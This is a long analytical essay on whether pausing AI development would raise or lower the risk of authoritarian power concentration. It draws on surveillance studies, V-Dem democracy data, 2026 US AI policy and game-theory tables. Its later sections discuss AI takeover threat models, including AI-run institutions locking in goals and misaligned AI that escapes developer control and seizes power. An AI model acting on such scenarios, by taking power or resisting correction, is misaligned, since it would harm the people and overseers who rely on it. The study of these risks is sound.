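For *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and records of nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. They found that after unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition software and more of the high-resolution cameras used with it.

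The software's effect on later protest was harder to measure, because the places that buy a lot of it also tend to have had more trouble. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the streets but is outside officials' control. In areas that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more software for both government and commercial customers, so spending on repression helped fund the industry that made repression easier.

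This is the best available evidence that AI has already helped an autocracy control its population, but it is indirect. The areas that bought software may also have hired more police or trained them better. Censorship might keep protests out of the news, particularly where the authorities are most capable. Facial recognition only helps officers find people and doesn't replace the officers, so the study can't show whether a ruler could do without police.

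The Chinese authorities also bought the software from private companies in a growing market, with no pause in place. A pause could have slowed this, but only if it covered surveillance systems and applied to the police.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems can enable authoritarianism by design, including in democracies. Its references include British police forces' use of live facial recognition and the American surveillance company Flock. A democracy can own such tools without becoming autocratic, but they would already be in place for a future leader who wanted to abuse them.

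### Regulators that mostly stayed within their limits

The United States has given safety regulators strong powers over dangerous technology for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down any commercial reactor. The Federal Aviation Administration kept Boeing's 737 MAX out of the air for 20 months after two crashes. Neither agency has become known for punishing a president's opponents. Critics say that the nuclear commission is too slow and strict, and that the aviation agency was too trusting because it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on the 737 MAX.

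The design of these agencies helped. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because lawmakers doubted that officials could judge the safety of an industry they were supposed to build. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members who serve staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

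A president also gains little politically from grounding an airliner. Broadcasting licences are more tempting because television stations report on politicians. In September 1972, a White House tape recorded President Nixon predicting that *The Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Some of his allies then challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but defending them cost it a lot of money, so the challenges punished it without Nixon having to order the regulator to refuse a renewal.

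The good record of nuclear and aviation regulation is only partly reassuring, since a government could use an AI licence against critics much more effectively than a reactor licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also become less independent. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. The statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal.

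### The condition of American checks and balances

How safe it would be to give a government new powers over AI depends partly on whether its legislature and courts still restrain it. V-Dem's ratings are the most detailed attempt to measure this. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines a score for elections and political freedoms, E, with a score for civil liberties and checks on the executive, C. Both run from 0 to 1, and V-Dem combines them as

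index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × E^1.585 × C.

The last term raises the score of countries that do well on both. A country with perfect elections and no checks on its leader would score only 0.25.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, including the United States, which fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries within a year. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy.

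| Measure for the United States | Earlier score | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.79 in 2023 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive (0 to 1) | 0.86 in 2024 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive (0 to 1) | 0.90 in 2024 | 0.84 |
| Oversight of the executive (0 to 4) | 3.2 in 2023 | 1.4 |
| Legislature investigates in practice (0 to 4) | 3.7 in 2023 | 2.3 |

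Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history, in data that go back to 1789. A similar decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade in Turkey. Weaker checks by Congress account for far more of the American decline than weaker checks by the courts. In 2025, an AI law that relied on congressional committees to catch abuses would have depended on the check that had weakened most.

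Critics question how reliable ratings like these are. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that rely less on judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that gloomy headlines may have influenced the experts, or that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such indicators miss. They say they can't rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect.

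*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examines part of this criticism using surveys of experts on American democracy. Those who had also rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but if most American political scientists share a bias, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

The criticism is stronger against V-Dem's global trend than against its account of Congress, because some of what Nord and colleagues describe is easy to check. Trump dismissed inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside government, at 17 or more agencies. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Whether the drop is 0.18 points or 0.08 is debatable, but it is hard to argue that oversight got stronger.

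V-Dem re-scores a country's elections only in years when it holds them, so the 2025 US figures still reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. They therefore see the 2026 midterms as decisive, because a flawed election could lower the index much further.

In *The Return of Dictatorship*, Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) distinguish democratic backsliding, which voters can still reverse, from "dictatorial drift", in which rulers jail or disqualify their main opponents and almost never lose power through an election. They cite Poland in 2023 as an example of backsliding and Belarus as an example of drift. In 2024 they also counted the United States among the backsliding countries, where would-be authoritarians had lost elections and had to accept the result.

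### Washington's moves towards control of AI

During 2026, the US government gained influence over AI companies without passing a licensing law. In his essay *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recounts long negotiations before the administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests and explain where they might fail. Leicht says officials have no statutory authority for this involvement. The companies go along partly because they fear what the administration might do otherwise, and partly because their own products increasingly alarm them. The administration has also refused to publish its framework on access to frontier models.

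Its public steps have been milder. On 29 September, Trump and a group of technology executives announced a voluntary White House accord. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

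On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The term therefore covers systems far weaker than those usually called superintelligence. He also asked for a proposed federal definition of the term. If Congress used a broad definition in a law, it could bring ordinary software under controls meant for the most dangerous systems.

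Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon technology official. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also examine how agencies could use their existing powers to respond better to AI hacks.

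Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as a way to strengthen Washington's grip on AI, but notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", so an administration planning a pause would be unlikely to choose him. Leicht thinks the individual moves are neither malicious nor part of a clever plan, and that officials often partly reverse them, but that some of the change usually remains and control keeps getting more concentrated. That reading is reasonable, but after only a few months it's too early to call this a settled trend.

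Nobody has shown that the administration used its influence over AI releases to favour an ally or punish a critic, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had. When a company delays a model after private talks with officials, there may be no written refusal for a judge to review and no published standard for a journalist to check the delay against. A licensing law that required written decisions and gave companies a right of appeal could leave a president with less freedom to influence releases than he has now.

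The American government has not left AI alone since the summer of 2026, so the fair comparison for a pause regime is informal control, which may well grow after the next serious incident. This complicates the usual objection to a pause, because critics tend to compare it with a government that doesn't intervene in AI.

### Applying the record to AI

These cases bear on only some steps in the argument that a pause leads to lasting autocracy. They show that officials misuse powers they hold for good reasons, and that legislatures often fail to stop them in time. But abuse is far from automatic, since nuclear inspectors and most governments during the pandemic mostly stayed within their limits. The danger seems greatest when a power helps a leader stay in office and its targets can't see how he is using it. AI controls would almost inherently help a leader stay in office, and how much their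 targets could see would depend on the law.

This evidence can't tell us how likely an AI pause is to damage democracy. Lührmann and Rooney's 75% figure compares democracies under emergency rule with other democracies, not countries that restrain AI with countries that don't. An AI regulator set up calmly, with its own budget and judges who can read its files, might be much safer than an emergency decree, while one that a frightened legislature created in nine days might be worse.

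Focusing on emergency powers can also hide slower changes. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago's law review, considers three ways terrorism might damage a democracy: by prompting the use of emergency powers, by leading the state to build a repressive apparatus, and by encouraging populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If AI incidents have similar effects, the inspectors, chip registers and monitoring tools that remain after a short pause could matter more than the powers that expired.

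No ruler has had AI soldiers and officials, so there is almost no historical evidence on whether anyone could remove one who did. Past recoveries are therefore less reassuring than they look. Voters in Poland could reverse the damage in 2023 because people ran the polling stations and counted the ballots, and the losing party's government had no machines to keep it in office. Even after dismissing 140,000 people, Erdoğan still needed humans to run Turkey's government.

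## Concentration of power without a pause

A future ruler may need far fewer people than Erdoğan did, whether or not any country pauses AI development. Power is divided today, with several companies selling similar systems and every army made up of people. Continued development would replace that division, so the dangers of a pause have to be compared with the distribution of power that would result.

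In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball adds taxpayers to the people a ruler might no longer need. If a government could raise its revenue from the output of data centres instead of from people's work, the public would also lose the bargaining power that comes from paying taxes, even without a coup. Ball, whose worry about centralised AI development Carlsmith was answering, considers concentrated power the largest AI risk in the long run. He now leads a team at OpenAI but writes for himself.

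### Who would control an aligned superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks continued development would concentrate power even if alignment worked. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (Qubit, 2026), a Hungarian article on the group's latest scenario, reports that the group expects a handful of people, or even one person, would then control the world's only army of superintelligences. Burg and Jekielek (2026), in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, quote Kokotajlo as saying that whoever controlled such an army "would be able to control the country, one way or another".

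Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. While that continues, a ministry or a customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another. The gap could widen quickly once AI does the research. Suppose a company three months ahead of its rival automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace.

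A company could use such a lead to slow down and work on safety. At a recent talk, Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, roughly 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people in the industry don't expect much voluntary restraint when it would matter most.

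A company could gain power without seizing it if others came to depend on its AI. Software developers already need AI to find the security holes that other people's AI can find, and Cotra expects auditors, police forces and armies to become dependent in the same way. She thinks this dependence would be extremely precarious even if the systems were aligned. A government that relied on one company's AI for its defence would find it hard to threaten that company.

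Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think it carries less of that risk than the current trajectory. The treaty's timing supports their view, because it aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research and turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. A ban that covered only superintelligence could come too late to prevent a concentration of power, since much weaker systems might be able to replace soldiers and officials.

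Some company leaders share the worry. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei's September interview with CBS, where he said one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. The article objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. A pause would at least move the decision to officials whom voters can remove, as long as voters keep that power.

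### Forethought's 23% estimate

Kokotajlo's group describes extreme concentration of power as the normal result of aligned superintelligence. An analysis published through Forethought's newsletter treats it as a serious risk but less likely than not. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

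The 23% figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If either condition is uncertain, the overall probability is lower. For illustration, an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and a 60% chance that alignment is solved by then would give 0.8 × 0.6 × 23%, or about 11%.

The method is to list the routes by which a tiny group could take control and give each a probability. Some of these probabilities are gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a big guess into smaller ones can reveal inconsistencies, but the result still rests entirely on judgement. No group of 25 people has ever controlled the world, so there is no record to check the numbers against, and the ranges around them are wide.

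The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. As nonplus explains, such a leader has to overcome his own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government doesn't face the same obstacle because he already commands the police and the army.

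That reasoning is sound for a company that grows powerful slowly and in public. It is less convincing if the government depends on the company in the way Cotra describes, or if automated research moves too fast for officials to follow. Company leaders also matter despite the 8% figure, because a company leader is a partner in the second of the two largest routes.

The threshold of 25 people excludes many bad outcomes. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a looser test, which a small group meets if AI lets it "severely disempower a majority of people" in a way that becomes entrenched. A ruling party with a few hundred real decision-makers could meet this test and still not count towards the 23%. So could a dictator who could never be removed from power in one country but had no control over the others.

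The split between the routes may be more useful to the pause debate than the total. A licensing law gives the state another way to stop a company that has become too powerful, so it should reduce the risk from the company-only routes. If it halved that risk, the total would fall by about 4 percentage points. But the other routes account for about 15 points, most of which involve a head of government. If the risk from those routes grew by a little over a quarter, it would cancel the reduction.

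### What the extra time would have to achieve

The strongest argument for a halt is that it could give courts, legislatures and other countries time to prepare. Carlsmith mentions this possibility and adds that even governments unconvinced by alignment risk might join a pause to stop one country from rushing to gain military supremacy.

But a halt may give the same rulers control earlier. The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge, and an American president and the Chinese leadership are also the most likely to follow the two largest routes in Forethought's analysis. They would get the chip registers and the remote switches years before anyone built a superintelligence. Even if the halt bound their own projects, they could use those years to fill the agency with loyalists and would then be well placed when development resumed.

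A halt can therefore add risk while it lasts and still leave some risk afterwards. Let d be the chance that the halt itself produces a lasting autocracy, a the chance that one arises after development resumes, and b the chance without any halt. The halt lowers the total only if

d + (1 − d) × a < b.

The table shows how low a has to be. The 23% column uses Forethought's figure as a rough proxy for b, and the 60% column uses a hypothetical figure for someone closer to Kokotajlo's view.

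| Risk added by the halt itself (d) | Later risk must fall below, if b is 23% | Later risk must fall below, if b is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.4% | 59.2% |
| 5% | 18.9% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 55.6% |
| 15% | 9.4% | 52.9% |

Someone who puts the risk of concentrated power without a pause at 23%, and thinks the pause itself adds a 10% risk, needs the extra time to cut the later risk by more than a third for the pause to lower the total. Someone who starts from 60% needs a cut of only about 7%. So people who think continued development will almost certainly concentrate power should accept a fairly risky pause, while people who think it probably won't should ask for good evidence that the time would be used well.

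At present that evidence is thin. Researchers can test whether an alignment method works on a given system, but Carlsmith notes that it may be harder to say when a society is "ready". In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of only a few dozen people working specifically on AI-enabled concentration of power. An extra five years would help a field of that size much less than a field of thousands, though a pause might attract more people. Meanwhile, the existing checks can weaken, as Congress's did in 2025.

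### Falling behind an autocracy

The argument so far assumes the halt binds everyone who matters. If only democracies stop, an autocracy could overtake them, which is one of the two largest routes in Forethought's analysis. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and thinks people in AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. He describes several ways to lose a lead. Democracies could regulate their own companies when autocracies don't, an international agreement could give the follower time to catch up, or the inspections needed to approve new systems could reveal the leader's methods.

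How quickly the lead would disappear depends partly on how much the follower copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo is less worried because he thinks American progress speeds up China's, so slowing American companies would also delay China. Gan assumes the same in a model where the follower needs twelve months to close a six-month gap. On either estimate, a democracy that paused alone for three years would spend most of that time behind.

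Even an agreement between the United States and China would last only a limited time if nobody enforced it in other countries. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would catch up with both in perhaps a couple of years.

Racing doesn't guarantee that democracies keep their lead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in an interview that AI companies are too easy to steal from. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, if American companies race to superintelligence without better security, China will steal the finished model. Christiano would pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment had caught up. He also worries that a company that built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety might lose it to thieves during the delay. A pause that begins before anyone has built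 such a system gives companies time to secure their buildings and networks, while a later pause leaves an extremely valuable system poorly protected.

Others want democracies to use a lead in AI to impose restraint. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to build military superiority, deny its rivals chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Either plan might prevent an autocracy from dominating the world. But each depends on one side becoming so strong that the other can't refuse, and the winning side's citizens would have to trust whoever commanded that strength. A president who wins the race in close partnership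 with a leading company removes the danger from foreign autocrats, but is already far along the other of Forethought's two largest routes to concentrated power.

Rivals might also hold each other back without an agreement. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which each country sabotages, or threatens to sabotage, any foreign project that gets too far ahead. The proposal would appeal to people who fear a central authority, because it doesn't need one. Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it stops working as soon as a country learns to defend its data centres.

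### When two countries would both hold back

Whether democracies have to choose between falling behind and racing depends on what their rivals would do. Carlsmith's stag hunt example gives a way to work this out. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

In this comparison, a surviving world led by your own country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a surviving world led by the rival is worth v. Carlsmith says only that the world after mutual restraint would be worth something between a world led by your country and one led by the rival, so its value here is the midpoint, (1 + v) ÷ 2. The table uses v = 0.5 and assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

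| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 plus half of 0.20 = 0.35 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether it holds back (0.675 for holding back against 0.50 for rushing) or rushes (0.35 for rushing against 0.20 for holding back). Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on trust. On these numbers, holding back is better if you think the chance that your rival will do the same is above 46%. A country that was certain to win a race would need more confidence, about 63%, because it has more to lose from holding back alone. This is one reason to expect the leader to be harder to persuade than the follower.

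Whether mutual restraint is stable also depends on the values in the table. With the halfway assumption, it is stable only if 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 is more than 0.5, so v must be above about 0.11. A government that considers a world led by its rival almost as bad as extinction will rush even if it is sure that the rival won't.

A government that considers the technology fairly safe will also rush. If v is 0.5, mutual restraint is worth at most 0.75, even if it removes the extinction risk completely. A leader who thinks rushing carries less than a 25% risk of extinction would therefore rather rush. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%, which is not an extreme estimate among safety researchers. A leader who accepted that estimate, treated it as the risk of rushing, and cared this much about winning might still rush.

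The incentives can also favor restraint more than the table suggests. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects may be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong on its own. If the total risk with both countries rushing were above about 73%, each would do better by holding back even if the other rushed, and mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome.

The example treats a country as a single person, which hides a conflict between a president and his citizens that matters for concentrated power. A president who would personally command the winning superintelligence may value that future at 1 and a world led by his rival at only 0.05. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.525, or about 0.47, to him, and he prefers to rush. His citizens might live under unchecked rulers either way and see much less difference between the two outcomes. If they value a world led by their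 own president at 0.6 and one led by the rival at 0.5, rushing against a rival who holds back is worth 0.30 to them and mutual restraint is worth 0.495. They would want an agreement, but the president negotiates for them and would rather not sign one.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

In her 2023 case against a pause, Nora Belrose also argued that unused chips and ideas would pile up, so AI capabilities would jump suddenly once the pause ended, leaving power with a few.

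The size of the jump depends on what the pause restricts. Suppose it lasts three years and limits only the size of training runs. If the stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, then by the end a developer can put about 64 × 27, or 1,700 times, as much effective compute into a run as at the start. Most of the change could then arrive within a few months, whereas without the pause the world would have had three years to get used to it. If governments also limited chip production and research, so that the stock of chips only doubled over the three years and algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the factor would be about seven, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

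This gives people who worry about concentrated power an uncomfortable choice. The measures that would keep the jump small, the caps on chip production and the restrictions on research, are also among those that give officials the most discretion.

A jump wouldn't necessarily favour one company. If several companies had similar stocks of chips and could start on the same day, they would stay close to one another, but they would all pull ahead of courts, smaller countries and everyone else who had prepared for weaker AI. The danger is greater if an official decides who may start first, or if a state project has continued during the pause.

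Carlsmith briefly lists such build-ups among the ways restraint could do harm. The step-by-step approval he prefers answers part of the objection, because each step would give other institutions a chance to adjust. But it would work only if the limits were lifted in an orderly way. A new president could abolish them in his first week, or the government could discover a rival's secret project and rush to catch up. Gan's agreement relies on the second possibility, since the threat to restart deters cheating. The longer the pause had lasted, the bigger the jump would be if anyone carried out the threat.

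Belrose's objection depends on how smooth continued development would be. Scher and colleagues think AI that does its own research could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. If that is likely, the choice is between a jump soon without a pause and a possible jump later after one, and a government that has had time to plan could at least decide in advance who gets access. If automated research speeds up progress only gently, continued development would be smoother than stopping and restarting, and Belrose's argument is much stronger.

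### Where a pause would move power

A pause could lower the risk of concentrated power, raise it or only shift it elsewhere, depending above all on whom the pause binds. The table gives judgements of how three arrangements would affect the main routes to concentrated power in Forethought's analysis. It covers only the period before the limits are lifted.

| Arrangement | Company leaders alone | A democratic leader with a company | An autocracy overtaking the democracies |
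|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy halts alone, its own state included, for longer than its lead | Lower in that country | Lower in that country | Higher |
| A democracy halts its companies but exempts its own state | Lower | Higher | Little change, if the state's projects keep up |
| The United States and China both halt, their states included | Lower | Lower | Lower, if the inspections work |

A short halt by one democracy is safer than the first row suggests. If the halt were shorter than the country's lead and companies used it to protect their models from theft, it might even reduce the chance that an autocracy gets ahead. By the estimates above, such a halt would last between six months and a year.

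The second arrangement most clearly relocates power, moving it from company leaders, whom a government can restrain, to a head of government, whom hardly anyone can restrain. People who mainly fear technology billionaires might welcome it, but by Forethought's numbers it would shrink the smaller part of the problem.

Only the third arrangement lowers all three risks, but it is the furthest from current politics. A single government could adopt either of the others without other countries' agreement. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain will use its year leading the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants human control at every level of AI development, which is far short of a halt, and Trump has dismissed any need for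 international guardrails.

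## Whether lasting autocracy is as bad as losing control to AI

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about a pause if they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Let k be the harm of lasting autocracy divided by the harm of AI takeover, with both measured against a future in which people stay free and in control. If k is 0, lasting autocracy would do no harm; if k is 1, it would be as bad as AI takeover; and if k is above 1, it would be worse.

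The value of k depends on how bad life would be under the regime, how long it could last, and what kind of future it would prevent. A regime can be terrible in one of these ways but not the others. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, as 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* notes, but their rule ended decades ago and the country survived. A ruler who kept everyone fed and entertained might do much less harm each year but far more in total if nobody could ever replace him.

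### Why past dictatorships ended

Totalitarian governments demand complete obedience from everyone they rule, and the main ones did not last long. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He points out in excerpts posted on Econlib (2005) that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, that Soviet leaders killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death.

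Caplan's answer centres on succession. A founder can stay ruthless for life, but the candidates to replace him know something about how people live elsewhere. Caplan thinks Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign influence, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the succession problem, and that the most dangerous political change is a move towards world government, because no freer country would be left to set an example.

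In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, part of an Econlib discussion of Orwell's *1984*, Caplan adds that revolutions bring fanatics to power, while established regimes attract cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the fanatics after two generations. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms without realising that they endangered his power, and was too squeamish to save it by mass murder.

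North Korea fits this account badly. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and is on its third leader, while the country has cut itself off and fallen far behind South Korea. Caplan considers hereditary dictators the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they don't have to be brutal to gain it, but the Kims show no sign of doing so. One family doesn't refute a general tendency, but it does show that a regime, especially one with nuclear weapons, can survive long after falling behind.

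In his chapter, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand or more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It roughly calculated this by assuming that a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself permanently would succeed only 5% of the time. Both figures are guesses, and they are hard to compare with Forethought's 23%, because fewer than 25 people could control humanity's future without running a totalitarian state.

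Caplan also warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that turns totalitarian. This is an argument against a pause only if the worries are overblown. When he repeated the warning on Econlib in 2008, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and he dismissed others, including AI. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 20% can share his fear of world government and still reject his view that inaction is underrated.

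### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that AI could remove the causes that brought down past regimes. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution run by such AI could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

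Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays rely partly on this idea, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his own treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it.

The institution would have to preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters would have wanted, but an AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders could apply their views to new ones. Its memory can also be copied to protect against errors. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Most of the copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times if there are three, and about once in 100,000 if there are five. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

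The institution would also have to keep the same goals, although its AI systems' values might change as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, let many copies vote, and have AI systems test and supervise one another. As a last resort, it could forbid any philosophy or research that might change the systems' values.

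The remaining task for an institution that already dominated the world would be to defeat challengers. It could build a far larger number of loyal AI workers than any opponent. With that many workers, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from raising a rival army.

Some of these steps are much better supported than others. Error correction is ordinary engineering, and Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about memory and challengers solid. They are less sure that the institution's goals would stay fixed, because nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably and they can't rule out every source of drift. If alignment stays unsolved, they think misaligned AI might end up in charge instead. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

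The biggest gap between *AGI and Lock-in* and the pause debate is political, because the institution in the paper starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which a president who takes over one country doesn't have. He would still face the foreign pressures that Caplan describes. But AI could weaken those pressures, because a country whose machines did its research could keep up with its rivals without letting its future leaders spend time abroad.

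It is also unclear how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't grow old. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Most dictators presumably lose power for other reasons first. But Stalin and Mao both died in office, so succession may matter most for the strongest regimes.

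To make a regime last a thousand years, AI would have to greatly reduce its yearly risk of collapse. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires a yearly risk of about 0.07%, and an even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Better surveillance alone is unlikely to achieve that, since a regime would have to eliminate nearly every cause of collapse, including ones nobody has thought of.

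A ruler wouldn't need to manage this immediately. Finnveden and colleagues point out that he could first secure his rule for a few decades, then use that time to develop the technology to secure it for a few centuries.

### A human ruler or a misaligned AI

If a regime could last that long, a lot would depend on what its ruler wanted. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for itself. Davidson calls it a rough research note, and he leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

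He first compares typical humans with typical AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful and honest. Developers can also monitor an AI system's behaviour, and to some extent its thinking, more closely than a society can monitor its members.

But a person willing to take over the world probably has worse values than the average person. An AI system that takes over is probably worse than average too, since it has defeated its developers' efforts to control it. Davidson thinks this selection effect could worsen the outlook more for AI than for humans, because people know much less about what AI systems will value.

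An invented example shows how this works. Suppose scores for moral values follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If any human or AI system scoring below −1 would seize power given the chance, the humans who would do so average −1.5 and the AI systems average −2.8. The AI systems that would seize power are therefore worse than the humans who would, even though AI systems are better on average.

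Davidson then questions this picture, arguing that whether an AI system takes over depends mainly on whether it respects rules and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its goals are. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers failed to make the system obedient, but weaker evidence that they failed to make it care about people.

He also expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI is less likely to be even if its goals are strange. He thinks an AI capable of taking over would avoid disastrous blunders, although a human ruler could also avoid them by following AI advice. However, a dictator who had already won and had more wealth than he could use would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

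Davidson's case relies heavily on how well AI systems behaved in early 2025, when he called them "really nice and ethical". Even then the evidence was mixed. A reply on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected experiments in which models played games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. The models had no money at stake, and all of them are now old.

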